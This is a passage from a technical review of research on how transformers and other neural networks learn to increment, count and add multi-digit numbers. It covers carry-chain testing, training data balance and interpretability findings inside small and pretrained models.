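Each step replaces a couple of neighbouring symbols, and models with just one or two layers learned to do this in both orders. They stayed above 99% accuracy on sequences 18 to 20 tokens longer than any in training. A network could therefore add one to a number of any length by repeating such a step until the marker disappears, but the number of passes would grow with the depth of the recursion. Models trained on complete answers struggled mainly with putting the steps together, including the last one.

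### Decimal numbers

*Improving Length-Generalization in Transformers via Task Hinting* (2023) reports a decimal version of the experiment. A four-layer decoder-only transformer took a number in the usual digit order and output its successor lowest digit first, so that 123 became 421. The training set had a million numbers of up to 10 digits, and the researchers made a tenth of them end in a run of 9s so that the set would include enough carries.

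They also tried two remedies. In the first, they trained the model on an extra task in which it wrote the carry beside each digit. In the second, they sharpened its attention as the text grew by multiplying the attention scores by a factor that rises with the logarithm of the length. This counteracts the tendency of attention weights to spread out over more tokens in a longer text.

| Percentage correct | 11 digits | 14 digits | 17 digits | 20 digits |
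|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 98.2 | 60.1 | 10 | 0.3 |
| Extra training on carries | 99.4 | 69.2 | 13.7 | 0.5 |
| Sharpened attention | 99.8 | 78.3 | 29 | 4 |

Carrying can't explain most of this decline. Even with the added 9s, about four in five numbers in such a training set need no carry, and for those numbers the model only has to change the last digit and copy the others. Unless the test numbers were very different, a score of 0.3% means the model failed to copy digits correctly.

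Copying is hard in this layout because the input and output run in opposite directions, so the distance between an output digit and the input digit it depends on grows by two tokens with each digit. It reaches 19 tokens for a 10-digit number and 39 for a 20-digit one. Removing the second operand therefore only partly removes the alignment problem, since the answer still has to line up with the input. This may also explain why sharper attention helped more than practice with carries.

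### Counting, where only the number of steps grows

Adding one repeatedly also makes the task longer. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues trained a transformer to count from one given number to another and then stop. Given 2 and 5, it should write 2, 3, 4, 5 and an end marker. Models trained on counts of up to 50 steps were almost perfect at 100 steps, and those with a training limit of 60 or more were almost perfect up to 150, the longest count tested.

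This result is much better than the digit-level results, but the task is also very different. Each number was a single token from an ordered set of 155, so adding one meant looking up the next token, with no digits and no carry. A count of 100 steps uses the same successor table as a count of 50, so only the number of steps is new.

The correct procedure for choosing each token is short:

1. Find the two numbers in the prompt.
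2. If the count has not started, write the starting number.
3. If the last token written is the final number, stop.
4. Otherwise, write the successor of the last token.

Zhou, Bradley and colleagues tested whether the models followed the counting algorithm by replacing the correct count with random tokens and looking at what each model wrote next. The models almost always gave the successor of the previous token, however scrambled the earlier sequence was, and they always began with the right number. Their mistakes were in when to stop, as models trained on short counts sometimes continued past the final number or ended too soon. Models with better length generalisation made these mistakes less often.

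Models generalised only when they were trained on counts of different lengths. When all the counts were the same length, a model could fit the data by stopping after a fixed number of tokens, without comparing the current number with the final one.

The counting result is good evidence that a transformer can learn to repeat a step and stop on a condition, but it is no evidence about carrying, because the task doesn't involve any. Digit-level tests such as Zhang's require the model to pass a carry along a number and find its end, but only for a single increment. They therefore don't test whether the model can keep incrementing, and a model could pass either kind of test while failing the other.

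### Heads that increment single tokens

Pretrained language models also contain components that look up the next item in a sequence. In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) searched for attention heads that do this. They fed each head a token such as "Monday" and checked whether its output favoured "Tuesday" over every other day. They repeated the test for the numbers 1 to 200, number words, months, letters and other ordered sets. They called a head a successor head if it passed for more than half of the tokens.

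They found such heads in several model families, including GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2, at sizes from 31 million to 12 billion parameters. They studied one head in Pythia-1.4B closely and found that it relied on a code for position shared across different kinds of sequence. For example, one component of the code is present in the model's vectors for 2, 32, 172, "second" and "February", whose positions all end in 2.

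Gould and colleagues edited this code by removing the component for 5 from "fifth" and adding the one for 7, and the head then predicted "eighth". Edits to a higher final digit worked in 89% of cases for the numbers 20 to 29 and 53% for months. Edits to a lower one worked much less well, because the head is generally biased towards later items. The components themselves lack this bias, so the researchers conclude that the head must also use other information. It would need other information in any case, because the final digit alone can't determine that 39 becomes 40 and not 50.

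The successor-head result is closer to the counting experiment than to Zhang's. The head can turn 199 into 200 with one lookup, even though all three digits change, because each number is a single token. There is no evidence in this result that the same head could carry through a number written as many tokens.

Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, tested how much three language models depend on successor heads. The models, each using about a billion parameters per token, had to continue sequences of days, months, ordinals or numbers, and got 76% to 81% right. Xu then disabled the five heads in each model whose attention looked most like a successor head's. Accuracy fell by 38 percentage points in Pythia 1B and 81 in OLMo 1B, but by only 2 in OLMoE 1B-7B. In OLMoE, disabling a group of heads that attend to the previous token lowered accuracy by 58 points.

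The same ability can therefore depend on different heads in different models. The size of the effect in OLMo is hard to interpret, because disabling five random heads in the same layer also caused an average drop of 58 points. Gould and colleagues chose heads by what they output, whereas Xu chose them by where they attend, so Xu's method could have missed an important successor head in OLMoE.

### Pretrained models that add one or count

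Zhang and colleagues also tested pretrained models, all now old. After fine-tuning on the binary task, GPT-2 fitted its training data almost perfectly but generalised worse than models from the T5 family. Among the small T5 models, the one pretrained on program code did best overall, and the reversed order was easier than the natural one.

GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 received ten examples in the prompt instead of being trained. GPT-4's best score on a first attempt was 45%, with reversed numbers and every step written out in the examples. Without written steps, it scored 20%. The scores are all multiples of 5%, which suggests that each setting had only about 20 problems. Even when the prompt included the rules, the models made mistakes. As in the counting experiment, stopping was harder than performing the step, and the most common mistake was continuing after the carry had ended, which accounted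 for 71% of GPT-4's errors.

More recent work has mostly studied counting. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) reports that models could reliably count one word in a paragraph but did considerably worse at counting several words at once. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) still describes counting as a fundamental difficulty, even for reasoning models, based on studies from 2024 and 2025. That claim is too broad for short lists. In *The Position Curse* (2026), Qwen3.5 models counted the items in lists of up to 20 with 78% accuracy at 2 billion parameters, 96% at 4 billion and 100% at 9 billion.

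*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) includes problems that add the same value repeatedly, up to 300 times. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 model, solved them at every length because it recognised the repeated addition and multiplied instead. Llama 3 8B failed from 25 repetitions onwards. Multiplying is a sensible method, but it means Haiku's score doesn't measure whether it can repeat an addition many times.

Having a model write out every number, one digit per token, would prevent that and also test carrying. Long carries would still be rare. In a count from 1 to 1,000, only the last step carries through three 9s.

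## Tests chosen by their carries

Long carries are as rare in random sums as they are in counting. A network that can't carry across many digits can therefore score almost perfectly on random sums, even very long ones. To detect this failure, researchers have to choose or build test sums that contain long carries.

### How rare long carries are

Of the 100 possible digit pairs in a column, 45 start a carry and only 10, those that add to 9, pass one on. The chance that k given columns all pass one on is therefore 10^(−k).

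In a sum of two 40-digit numbers, a carry that passes through at least six columns can start in any of the 34 lowest columns, so the chance that a random sum contains one is about 34 × 0.45 × 10^(−6), or 1.5 in 100,000. A test of 1,000 random sums has a 98.5% chance of containing no such carry.

An n-digit sum contains on average 0.45 × (n − k) × 10^(−k) carries that pass through at least k columns, so making the numbers ten times longer adds only about one column to the longest expected carry. The table gives the scores of an imaginary model that adds correctly except when a carry has to pass through a certain number of columns.

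| Columns at which the model fails | Score on random 40-digit sums | Score on random 100-digit sums |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 15% | 0.8% |
| 2 or more | 84% | 64% |
| 3 or more | 98.3% | 95.7% |
| 4 or more | 99.8% | 99.6% |
| 6 or more | 99.998% | 99.996% |

A model that fails only when a carry must pass through three or more columns makes so few errors on random sums that they could be mistaken for occasional slips. The AdderBoard contest, run by Papailiopoulos, tests models on 10,000 random pairs of numbers with up to ten digits and only ten edge cases, which include the longest possible carries. The pass mark is 99%. A model with this fault would still score about 99.6%, even if it got all ten edge cases wrong. Only a score of 100% shows that an entry can handle all the edge cases.

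*InversionView* (2024) describes a real adder with a similar fault. It erred only on sums whose tens digits add to 9, where the carry into the hundreds depends on the ones column. It got 80% of these sums right, compared with 50% for guessing. Only a tenth of random sums are of this kind, so the adder would score about 98% on a random test.

### Counting carries and counting chains

Carry chains matter to engineers too. *Mathematical Modeling of General Inaccurate Adders* (2016) calls them the fundamental issue in designing fast adding circuits. But a sum with many carries does not necessarily have a long chain:

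| Sum | Columns that produce a carry | Longest run of such columns | Most columns one carry passes through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 505 + 505 = 1010 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 999 + 999 = 1998 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 381 + 619 = 1000 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

In 999 + 999, every column produces a carry by itself, so a model can find each carry by looking one column to the right. In 381 + 619, the carry into the thousands depends on the ones digits. *Carry Propagation in Multiplication by Constants* (2008) makes the same distinction with the binary sum 0101 + 1111, which has four carries in a row that form two separate chains.

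Some tests of "hard" carries measure only runs of consecutive carries. Jelassi and colleagues sorted their encoders' errors by the total number of carries and by the longest run. Having more than three carries, or more than two in a row, made no further difference. But most columns in a long run start their own carry, so this result doesn't show that long chains, in which each carry depends on the one before, are harmless.

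*Shattered Compositionality* includes a test in which every column of a sum must produce the largest possible carry. The small models tested had scored above 97% on random three-digit sums. They stayed generally accurate on this test, though less so as the number of operands rose from two to four. The test is harder than a random one, but it contains few long carry chains. With two operands, fewer than 3 in 100 qualifying sums have a carry that passes through both the tens and the hundreds.

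### The Neural GPU

This line of testing began with *Neural GPUs Learn Algorithms* (Kaiser and Sutskever, 2015), which introduced a network that stores the problem in a row of cells and repeatedly updates every cell by the same learned rule, using only nearby cells. The number of updates grows with the length of the input, so a carry can cross the whole number.

The Neural GPU was trained on binary numbers of up to 20 bits, written lowest digit first, with 10,000 examples of each length. In tests on random numbers, it got every sum completely right at every reported length, up to 2,000 bits. The best competing design, a recurrent network with a memory stack, got 88% right at 100 bits and none at 200. Both results are the best of 729 runs.

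The 2,000-bit numbers in the test were a hundred times longer than any in the training set, but the carries were hardly harder. In binary, a column starts a carry when both bits are 1 and passes on an incoming carry when exactly one bit is 1. The longest carry in a random 2,000-bit sum typically passes through about nine columns. A training set of 200,000 random sums like Kaiser and Sutskever's should already include carries that pass through about 15 columns, and fewer than one in a hundred of the 2,000-bit sums would have had a longer carry than that.

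Price, Zaremba and Sutskever (2016), in *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU*, tested carrying directly. Their trained models also got more than 99% of much longer random sums completely right. But on sums built to have long carries, the binary models typically failed beyond about 20 carry steps, and most of the decimal models became unreliable after 6.

These two limits correspond to almost the same rarity, because 2^20 is about 10^6. The binary limit also matches the length of the training numbers, which had 20 digits, so either length or rarity could explain it. The decimal limit is far below 20, which suggests that rarity caused it, because the training sums had room for much longer carries but almost never contained them.

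Price and colleagues then trained the decimal adder with 1,121 different seeds and recorded the carry length at which each model's error rate passed 50%:

- For 94% of the models, it was between 7 and 9 digits.
- For about 5%, it was at least 33.
- For 1%, it was at least 52.
- The best model reached 112.

Almost no model fell between 9 and 33, so training seems to have produced two different kinds of solution. The successful models handled carries much longer than any that a 20-digit sum can contain. Testing on random sums would hardly distinguish the two groups, because a model that fails only when a carry passes through eight or more columns gets about four in ten million random 100-digit sums wrong.

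Even the best models could carry through only a limited number of digits. Price and colleagues estimated from the distribution that it would take about 200 million training runs to find a model that could carry through 1,000. A power law fitted to the percentages they give suggests a few million, but either figure makes repeated training a poor way to get a reliable adder.

Adding the rare sums with long carries to the training data taught the models to handle those cases without teaching them to carry indefinitely. The models then usually got carries of length 20 right, the longest that fit in the training numbers, but not those of length 30.

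Price and colleagues found that their multiplication models sometimes failed on single digits with many leading zeros. One model got 38 of the 100 such products wrong. Models with different seeds failed on different products, so averaging several models could remove these errors. Averaging didn't help when a carry had to pass through many digits, because all the models consistently failed on those problems.

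Freivalds and Liepins (2017), in *Improving the Neural GPU Architecture for Algorithm Learning*, made training more dependable. After training on products of 20-bit numbers, all five of their models got more than 90% of the output bits right for 2,000-bit numbers, and two got more than 99%. Even the best model, though, got at least one bit wrong in 19 of 1,024 products at that length. Most of the models also made a few errors on short products, including some from the training set. The test inputs were random, so these results do not show how long a carry the improved models could handle.

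### When every digit rule is in the training data

The Neural GPU's decimal failures could partly reflect cases missing from its training data. Results from Shintani's small model rule out one version of this explanation. Its two-digit training sums covered all 200 column cases, but its accuracy still fell from 92% to 0.08% when the numbers had an extra zero in front.

Those 200 cases all occur in the ones or tens column. In the hundreds column, the training examples include at most 0 + 0, with or without a carry. A network that learns a separate rule for each position therefore learns almost nothing about adding hundreds.

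Shintani fixed the failures one at a time by adding training examples aimed at each. Most comparisons include a control model that received the same amount of extra data without the content being tested. The tests included padded two-digit sums and three sets of real three-digit sums: sums with no carry into the hundreds, such as 241 + 320; sums with a carry into the hundreds, such as 289 + 173; and sums with a carry into the thousands, such as 782 + 289.

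Shintani first compared six versions of a one-layer network, with five seeds each. Four used a different position encoding, such as a simplified form of position coupling, or none at all, and none of these four got more than 0.06% of the padded sums right. Another version kept the original encoding but also trained on padded sums, and it got 44% of them right. Its accuracy on the ordinary two-digit layout was only 59%, compared with 92% for the original, so the network may have been too small to learn both layouts well.

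Position coupling failed in Shintani's models, which trained on numbers of a single length. Cho and colleagues also used shared labels but trained their models on many lengths, and those models added numbers several times longer than those in training. Shared labels may help a network extend a pattern across lengths without being enough for it to learn that pattern from a single length.

After the layout repair, the models still failed on sums involving three-digit numbers because they only wrote the carry from the tens column as the hundreds digit. The training problems added numbers below 100, so no answer exceeded 198. The hundreds digit was therefore always 0 or 1, and it was 1 exactly when the tens column produced a carry. Copying the carry fits this data as well as the correct rule, which adds the carry to the hundreds digits of the two numbers.

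Shintani compared the scores that the network gave to the flag digit and the true digit. In three sets of probe sums, the flag digit scored higher by 99 to 288 points on average. After further training on extra copies of familiar sums, it still led by 102 to 336 points, but after training on examples aimed at the hundreds digit, the true digit led by 30 to 110. This is good evidence that the content of the new examples mattered, not just the additional training.

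The carry repair raised exact match to only 2.5% to 4.5%. In sums with no carry into the hundreds, the models now got the top two digits right 69% of the time, but when they did, they got both lower digits right only 5% of the time.

In the next comparison, models that already had the carry repair were then trained on one of four sets of extra examples. Examples aimed only at the upper digits barely helped, those aimed at the lower digits helped more, and those that taught the lower digits together with the correct upper ones helped most. The order was the same in a two-layer network, where teaching both beat lower-digit training for all five seeds on all three sets of sums.

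By this stage, when the two-layer network got the top two digits right but the answer wrong, only the tens digit was wrong in 95% to 97% of cases. That digit tended to be too low when the tens column produced no carry and too high when it produced one. In a final experiment with ten seeds, examples aimed at this error raised exact match on the sums with a carry into the thousands from 66.4% to 82.2%, and did better than the control for nine seeds.

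| Training, with exact match on three-digit sums | No carry into hundreds | Carry into hundreds | Carry into thousands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layout repair, with duplicate examples as control | 0% | 0.02% | 1.2% |
| Layout repair, with examples for the hundreds digit | 3.3% | 4.5% | 2.5% |
| Carry repair, with control examples | 31.0% | 41.6% | 39.0% |
| Carry repair, with upper and lower digits taught together | 54.1% | 70.0% | 58.5% |
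| Two-layer network, with control examples | 70.6% | 74.9% | 66.4% |
| Two-layer network, with examples for the tens digit | 79.7% | 85.5% | 82.2% |

The controls support each separate claim about which examples helped, but the rows do not follow one network through its training. The controls for the third repair already scored 31% or more, far above the models with the second repair, and the last two rows come from a larger network.

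Shintani's evidence comes from networks with one or two layers and vectors of 16 or 32 numbers. Shintani did not systematically vary the model size, the optimiser or the way of writing sums, and inferred the carry-flag behaviour from outputs, scores and attention rather than a full analysis of the weights. A larger network trained on several lengths might never go through these stages. The tests also stop at three digits, where a carry can pass through at most two columns, so they provide little evidence about long chains. They do show that a network can fail to apply digit rules in a new column even when its training data contains every rule.

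### Random and structured splits

The lookup table lists the column cases that occur in training, along with the digit and carry each produces. It solved every sum when Shintani used a random fifth of the sums as the test, but did much worse when Shintani chose the test sums by their structure.

The table scores 1.000 on the random split because the training set almost certainly contains every entry it needs. For any pair of tens digits, 45 of the 100 possible pairs of ones digits produce a carry. The table would lack the entry for those tens digits with a carry only if all 45 sums fell into the test set, which has a probability of about 0.2^45. A network could pass this test by learning the 200 entries and where to use them in a two-digit sum.

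The table scored 0.000 on the carry-chain split. Suppose, for example, that the test set contains every sum in which both columns produce a carry. The training set then has no column in which digits that add to 9 or more also receive a carry. This leaves 55 of the table's 200 entries missing, and each test sum needs one of them. Shintani found that letting the table treat 5 + 7 and 7 + 5 as the same raised the score from 0 to 0.850 when the missing entries were pairs of ones digits. The rule left the score at 0 on the carry-chain split because both orders were missing.

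A score of 0.000 here means that looking up familiar columns can't solve the test. It does not measure how far a network can carry. A network that fails on this split may not have learned that 5 + 5 + 1 makes 11. Price and colleagues' long-carry sums are a better test of carrying, because they use the same column cases as short carries and only lengthen the chain.

### Balancing the training and test data

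Random sampling can also hide a weakness in handling different lengths. About 90% of random numbers below 10^60 have 60 digits. In *Investigating the Limitations of Transformers with Simple Arithmetic Tasks* (2021), a pretrained model with 220 million parameters, fine-tuned on such numbers, scored 100% on a random test but 1.4% on a test with an even spread of lengths. After training on an even spread, it scored 100% on both tests.

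*Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* balanced its training set to have equal numbers of three-digit sums with 0, 1, 2 and 3 carries. Compared with balancing only the number of digits, this raised accuracy on three-carry sums from 95.9% to 98.2%, cutting errors by more than half, but overall accuracy rose only from 98.1% to 98.3%.

Balancing the number of carries is still common. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) does this to train a model to multiply four-digit numbers, and *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) does it for test sums of 2, 4 and 6 digits. But a set balanced this way can still have few long carry chains, as 999 + 999 shows.

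Zhou, Bradley and colleagues balanced their training data by the length of the carry chain. For each sum, they picked a chain length at random between 0 and the length of the numbers, then picked a random sum with a chain of that length. Their hard test used the longest possible chain for each number length, as in 381 + 619. A random test of 50-digit sums almost certainly wouldn't include such a chain, because the probability of one is about 0.45 × 10^(−49) per sum.

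Only the models that wrote the highest digit first needed this balancing. Most of those that wrote the lowest digit first solved every hard 50-digit sum after training on random sums, once the training numbers had more than 40 digits. Balancing worked better here than adding long carries did for Price and colleagues, perhaps because the networks and formats were so different. In both experiments, the longer carry chains in training ruled out a shortcut that ignores them, but only the models in the later experiment could handle chains longer than those in training.

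Others add difficult cases without aiming for an even spread. The first model in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024) failed on carries that pass through several columns. The remedy was to change some digits of one number in random sums so that those columns added to 9. These sums and other edge cases made up 60% of the new training data.

Carry-heavy data may also make training more reliable. Zarechnev's *MicroAdder* (2026) trained tiny transformers to add 10-digit numbers. A 74-parameter model learned the task with all three seeds tried when the training mix started at 80% carry-heavy examples. A 75-parameter model succeeded with only about one seed in ten when the mix had 30%. Zarechnev also switched from phasing out the carry-heavy examples based on accuracy to phasing them out on a fixed schedule, so the comparison does not show how much the larger share contributed.

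A balanced test is useful even when the training data are random. Lee and colleagues built one with at least 500 sums for each length of carry chain. They gave it to models that had trained first on correct sums of up to 10 digits, then on their own answers to sums of up to 19 digits. The models that wrote the lowest digit first were nearly perfect at every chain length up to 20. Those that wrote the highest digit first fell to 80% on chains of length 20, although their training data had contained hardly any long chains.

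The 80% is the more surprising result. If the model writes the lowest digit first, carrying through 20 columns means repeating the same small step 20 times, but if it writes the highest digit first, it has to work out the whole chain of carries before it writes anything.

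## What is found inside networks that add

A network that writes the highest digit first and still gets long carries right must somehow find where each carry starts, but its answers don't show how. Two networks can give the same answer to every test sum while using different methods, one of which fails on numbers one digit longer. Evidence from inside the networks can distinguish the methods, because a correct account of a network's method lets us predict which untested sums it will get wrong.

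Much of this evidence comes from linear probes, which are simple classifiers that researchers train on a network's internal vectors to predict some quantity, such as whether the tens column produces a carry. If a probe is accurate on new sums, the vectors contain that information, though the network may not use it.

Causal interventions test whether the network uses what has been found inside it. The researcher changes something inside the network as it runs and checks whether the answer changes as expected. The researcher can ablate a part, replacing its output with zeros or an average, or patch it, replacing its output with what the same part produced on a different problem. Zhang and colleagues used such interventions to reconstruct the successor procedure.

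Probe results on digit tasks mean little without comparisons to the raw digits and to a network with random weights. Gomezjurado Gonzalez (2026), in *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization*, trained transformers on a task that halves even numbers and turns an odd number n into 3n + 1, with all numbers written in base 8. A probe could read the input's remainder after division by 16 perfectly from the trained network, but also from the random network and from the raw digits. Its accuracy differed between the two networks only for quantities that combine several digits. For the first digit of the result, the probe was 61% accurate on the raw digits, 85% on the random network and 99.5% on the trained one.

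### A one-layer adder

*Understanding Addition in Transformers* (Quirke and Barez, 2023) analyzes a transformer with one layer and three attention heads that adds two 5-digit numbers. The numbers were in ordinary digit order, so the model had to write the highest digit of the answer first. It learned the answer digits at different rates and computed each one just before writing it, without passing anything from one digit to the next.

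For the thousands digit, the three heads read three neighbouring columns:

- One head adds the two thousands digits and ignores any carry, which gives ten possible results.
- Another finds whether the hundreds column produces a carry, adds to 9, or does neither.
- The remaining head finds whether the tens column produces a carry.

The second part of the layer, the MLP, then combines these results. There are 10 × 3 × 2 = 60 combinations, and Quirke and Barez suggest that the MLP has memorised the right digit for each, although they did not test this.

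The ablations support the rest of the account. On sums without carries, ablating the head that adds the digits raised the network's loss (the measure of error that training reduces) from 0.05 to 3.7, while ablating either of the other two heads raised it only to 0.08. When the researchers ablated all the heads at a single step, usually only one digit of the answer was wrong.

A method that looks only two columns to the right must fail on longer carry chains. In 445 + 555, the tens and hundreds columns both add to 9, and the carry starts in the ones. The network would have to look three columns to the right to write the leading 1, so the published pseudocode gives 0000 instead of 1000. Quirke and Barez predicted this kind of failure from their analysis and then confirmed it on test sums.

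Only about 1.3% of random 5-digit sums contain a carry that passes through two or more columns, so the method should get nearly 99% of random sums right. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, a later paper by Quirke and Barez with Clement Neo, reports a matching 99% accuracy for this network. But it also gives the network's answer to 555 + 446 as 0901, the answer a rule that checks only one column ahead would produce, whereas the original pseudocode gives 0001. However, a network that checked only one column ahead would get only about 83% of random sums right, so the overall accuracy favours the original account.

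### Adders with more layers

Adding a second layer fixed the one-layer network's errors, while more training on long carries and extra attention heads did not. Quirke, Neo and Barez then trained 46 small networks, nearly all with two to four layers, and 29 of them made fewer than ten errors in a million questions.

In their account of how these networks add, each column has one of three values instead of a yes-or-no carry: 1 if it always produces a carry, 0 if it never does, and U (uncertain) if its digits add to 9. Two neighbouring columns combine to give the left column's value, or the right column's if the left is U. For 555 + 446, the columns from left to right are U, U and 1. The first two combine to U, and U with 1 gives 1, so the answer starts with a 1. This is the parallel carry condition from the theoretical work, arranged so that a network can apply it while reading from left to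 right.

The researchers worked out this algorithm by examining the trained networks, then tested it on four of them with patches. When a patch changed only the carry that decided a digit, exactly that digit changed. Patches that left this carry the same had no such effect. In one 5-digit network, they kept the 48 of 152 parts that their map marked as useful and replaced the outputs of the rest with averages. The network kept 94% of its accuracy, compared with none when they chose 48 parts at random. The result depends somewhat on how the outputs are replaced, since a harsher method left only 62%.

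Ablating the parts of these networks one at a time can miss parts that matter, because other parts do the same job. The researchers' map of a 6-digit network that both added and subtracted left out about ten parts that subtraction needed. Several attention heads delivered the same borrow to the answer, so ablating any one of them did almost nothing, while patching them together changed the digit every time.

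An automated search found the same basic plan in all 27 networks that added accurately, although the heads that carried out each step varied between networks. Each network was trained on numbers of only one length, so the shared plan shows that training tends to arrive at the same solution for different lengths, but not that any one network could add longer numbers than it was trained on.

### One-digit lookahead in pretrained models

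Networks trained only on sums can use all their capacity for carrying. In *The Lookahead Limitation*, Baeumel and colleagues studied how pretrained language models handle it. They tested Mistral-7B, Gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B on sums of 2 to 11 three-digit numbers, with 5,000 problems for each number of operands, both with and without a worked example in the prompt.

Without an example, the models got 93% to 99% of two-number sums right. With four numbers, accuracy fell to 60% for Llama-3, 42% for Mistral and 38% for Gemma. With six, none got more than 11%.

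The researchers probed each model just before it wrote the hundreds digit of a two-number sum. In Mistral and Gemma, which write one digit at a time, the probes reliably identified the hundreds digit and were less accurate on the tens digit. Their accuracy on the ones digit never exceeded 24%, compared with about 10% for guessing. This suggested that the models look only one column ahead.

Baeumel and colleagues turned the idea into a rule. Let t be the digit sum of the next column to the right, and let c_max be the largest carry that could arrive there, which is 9k/10 rounded down for k operands. The carry into the current column is then one of two values:

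- floor(t / 10), if nothing arrives in the next column
- floor((t + c_max) / 10), if the largest possible carry arrives

If the two values agree, the rule gives the right carry. If they differ, it picks one at random.

For 147 + 293, the tens digits add to 13, or 14 with a carry from the ones. Either way, the carry into the hundreds is 1, so the rule correctly gives 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 as the first digit of 440. For 147 + 255, the tens digits add to 9, or 10 with a carry from the ones. The carry into the hundreds could therefore be 0 or 1, and the rule picks the wrong one half the time, starting the answer with 3 instead of 4.

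Such cases are more common with more operands. With four, the incoming carry can be as large as 3, so a column is ambiguous if its sum ends in 7, 8 or 9. Nine of the 37 possible sums from 0 to 36 do (7, 8, 9, 17, 18, 19, 27, 28 and 29). In 186 + 261 + 198 + 256, the tens digits add to 28, so the carry into the hundreds could be 2 or 3. It is 3 because the ones column carries 2, which raises the tens sum to 30.

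The team tested the rule on two-number sums with five sets of 100 problems, one for each way the lower columns can affect the hundreds digit. The table gives the percentage of correct hundreds digits.

| Carry pattern | Example | Mistral | Gemma | Llama-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No carry, tens do not add to 9 | 231 + 124 = 355 | 100 | 100 | 99 |
| Carry from the ones stops in the tens | 236 + 125 = 361 | 100 | 99 | 100 |
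| Carry from the ones passes through the tens | 246 + 155 = 401 | 77 | 81 | 100 |
| Carry starts in the tens | 252 + 163 = 415 | 100 | 99 | 100 |
| No carry, tens add to 9 | 256 + 142 = 398 | 71 | 86 | 100 |

Mistral and Gemma made nearly all their errors in the two sets where the tens add to 9, as the rule predicts. Llama-3 made none there, because it writes all three digits as one token. To test how it handles carries between tokens, the researchers gave it 6-digit sums, which it writes as two three-digit tokens. It made many more errors on the last digit of the first token when a carry began in the tens of the second token, which it had not yet written, and passed through the hundreds, as in 111,382 + 111,634.

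### How well the rule fits

Baeumel and colleagues counted 18 safe column sums and one ambiguous one for two operands, and predicted an accuracy of (18 + 0.5) / 19 = 97.4%. This is too high because it treats all 19 sums as equally likely. Two random digits add to 9, the ambiguous sum, one time in ten, so the rule should be right 95% of the time. The last digit of a sum of random digits is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, so with k operands, for k up to ten, a share (k − 1)/10 of columns is ambiguous. The table compares both predictions with the models' accuracy on the hundreds digit when the prompt included an example.

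| Operands | Ambiguous sums | Published prediction | Prediction for random digits | Gemma | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 of 19 | 97.4% | 95% | 98.1% | 97.5% |
| 3 | 4 of 28 | 92.9% | 90% | 96.5% | 93.8% |
| 4 | 9 of 37 | 87.8% | 85% | 90.7% | 81.4% |
| 5 | 16 of 46 | 82.6% | 80% | 83.9% | 70.8% |

After the correction, the rule no longer closely matches the two models on sums of two numbers, and both models do better than it. They also do better than any rule that uses only the next column could. Always assuming that no carry arrives from the ones would be right slightly more often than a coin toss, but it would still get only about 96% of these sums right.

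The results on the five sets of problems are consistent. A model with no information about the ones column would average 50% over the two ambiguous sets, however it guessed. Mistral averaged 74% and Gemma about 84%, so both must have had some such information, even though the probe could seldom identify the ones digit. A rough estimate of the rest of the sum can be enough to determine many carries without determining any digit exactly.

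Limited lookahead also can't explain all of the collapse in accuracy with more operands. The ones digit of a sum needs no lookahead, but with four operands and no example in the prompt, Gemma got that digit right only 58% of the time and Mistral 64%. Baeumel and colleagues acknowledge that the models fall below the rule's prediction for 8 to 11 operands, and suspect that such sums are rare in training text. There is good evidence that carries from beyond the next column cause particular errors, but much weaker evidence that a one-digit limit accounts for the models' overall performance.

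### Heuristics, rotations, digit pathways and stages

Researchers who have looked inside pretrained models disagree about whether the models use an algorithm to add. If a model instead relies on a collection of tricks for familiar numbers, there is no reason to expect it to succeed on longer ones.

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues examined four models, including Llama-3-8B, on problems whose numbers and answers each fit in one token. By patching one part at a time, they traced the answer to individual MLP neurons in the middle and late layers. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to produce the answers. Most followed simple rules. One, for instance, was active when the result of a subtraction was between 150 and 180, and raised the scores of the tokens in that range. For 226 − 68, many such neurons each add a little to the score of 158,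 making it the top answer.

The team could assign 91% of the most important neurons to such a rule. When they ablated all the neurons of one type, accuracy fell more on problems to which the rule applied than on others. They conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or a memorised table. Problems the model got wrong had no fewer relevant neurons than those it got right, but the neurons supported the correct answer slightly less strongly.

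Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found something more orderly in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B, two of which Nikankin and colleagues had also studied. Using the numbers 0 to 99, they showed that each model's vector for a number a is close to a combination of nine quantities:

- a itself
- cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

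Each cosine and sine pair places the number on a circle, like the hand of a clock that goes round once every T steps. The model adds by turning the hand for one number by the angle for the other, and no step in this method passes a carry from one column to the next. In 57 + 48, the hand on the circle of 10 goes to 0.7 + 0.8 = 1.5 turns, which points to 5. The hand on the circle of 100 goes to 0.57 + 0.48 = 1.05 turns, which points to 5 out of 100, and the straight-line part shows that the total is near 105.

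Their evidence includes interventions on GPT-J. Patching in the full vector for the first number restored 8.3 points of the correct answer's score, and patching in the nine-quantity approximation restored 7.2. The approximation did worse than a general-purpose one of equal size on three other tasks, including division by 5, so the models must also store numbers in ways it doesn't capture.

In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) found separate groups of neurons for the ones, tens and hundreds. They ran a model on 347 + 231 = 578 but replaced the activity of its ones group with that group's activity from 261 + 512 = 773. If the groups are independent, the answer should become 573. In Llama-3-8B, such swaps produced exactly the predicted answer in 51% of cases for the ones, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. In the 70-billion-parameter version, the figures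 were 24%, 15% and 33.5%.

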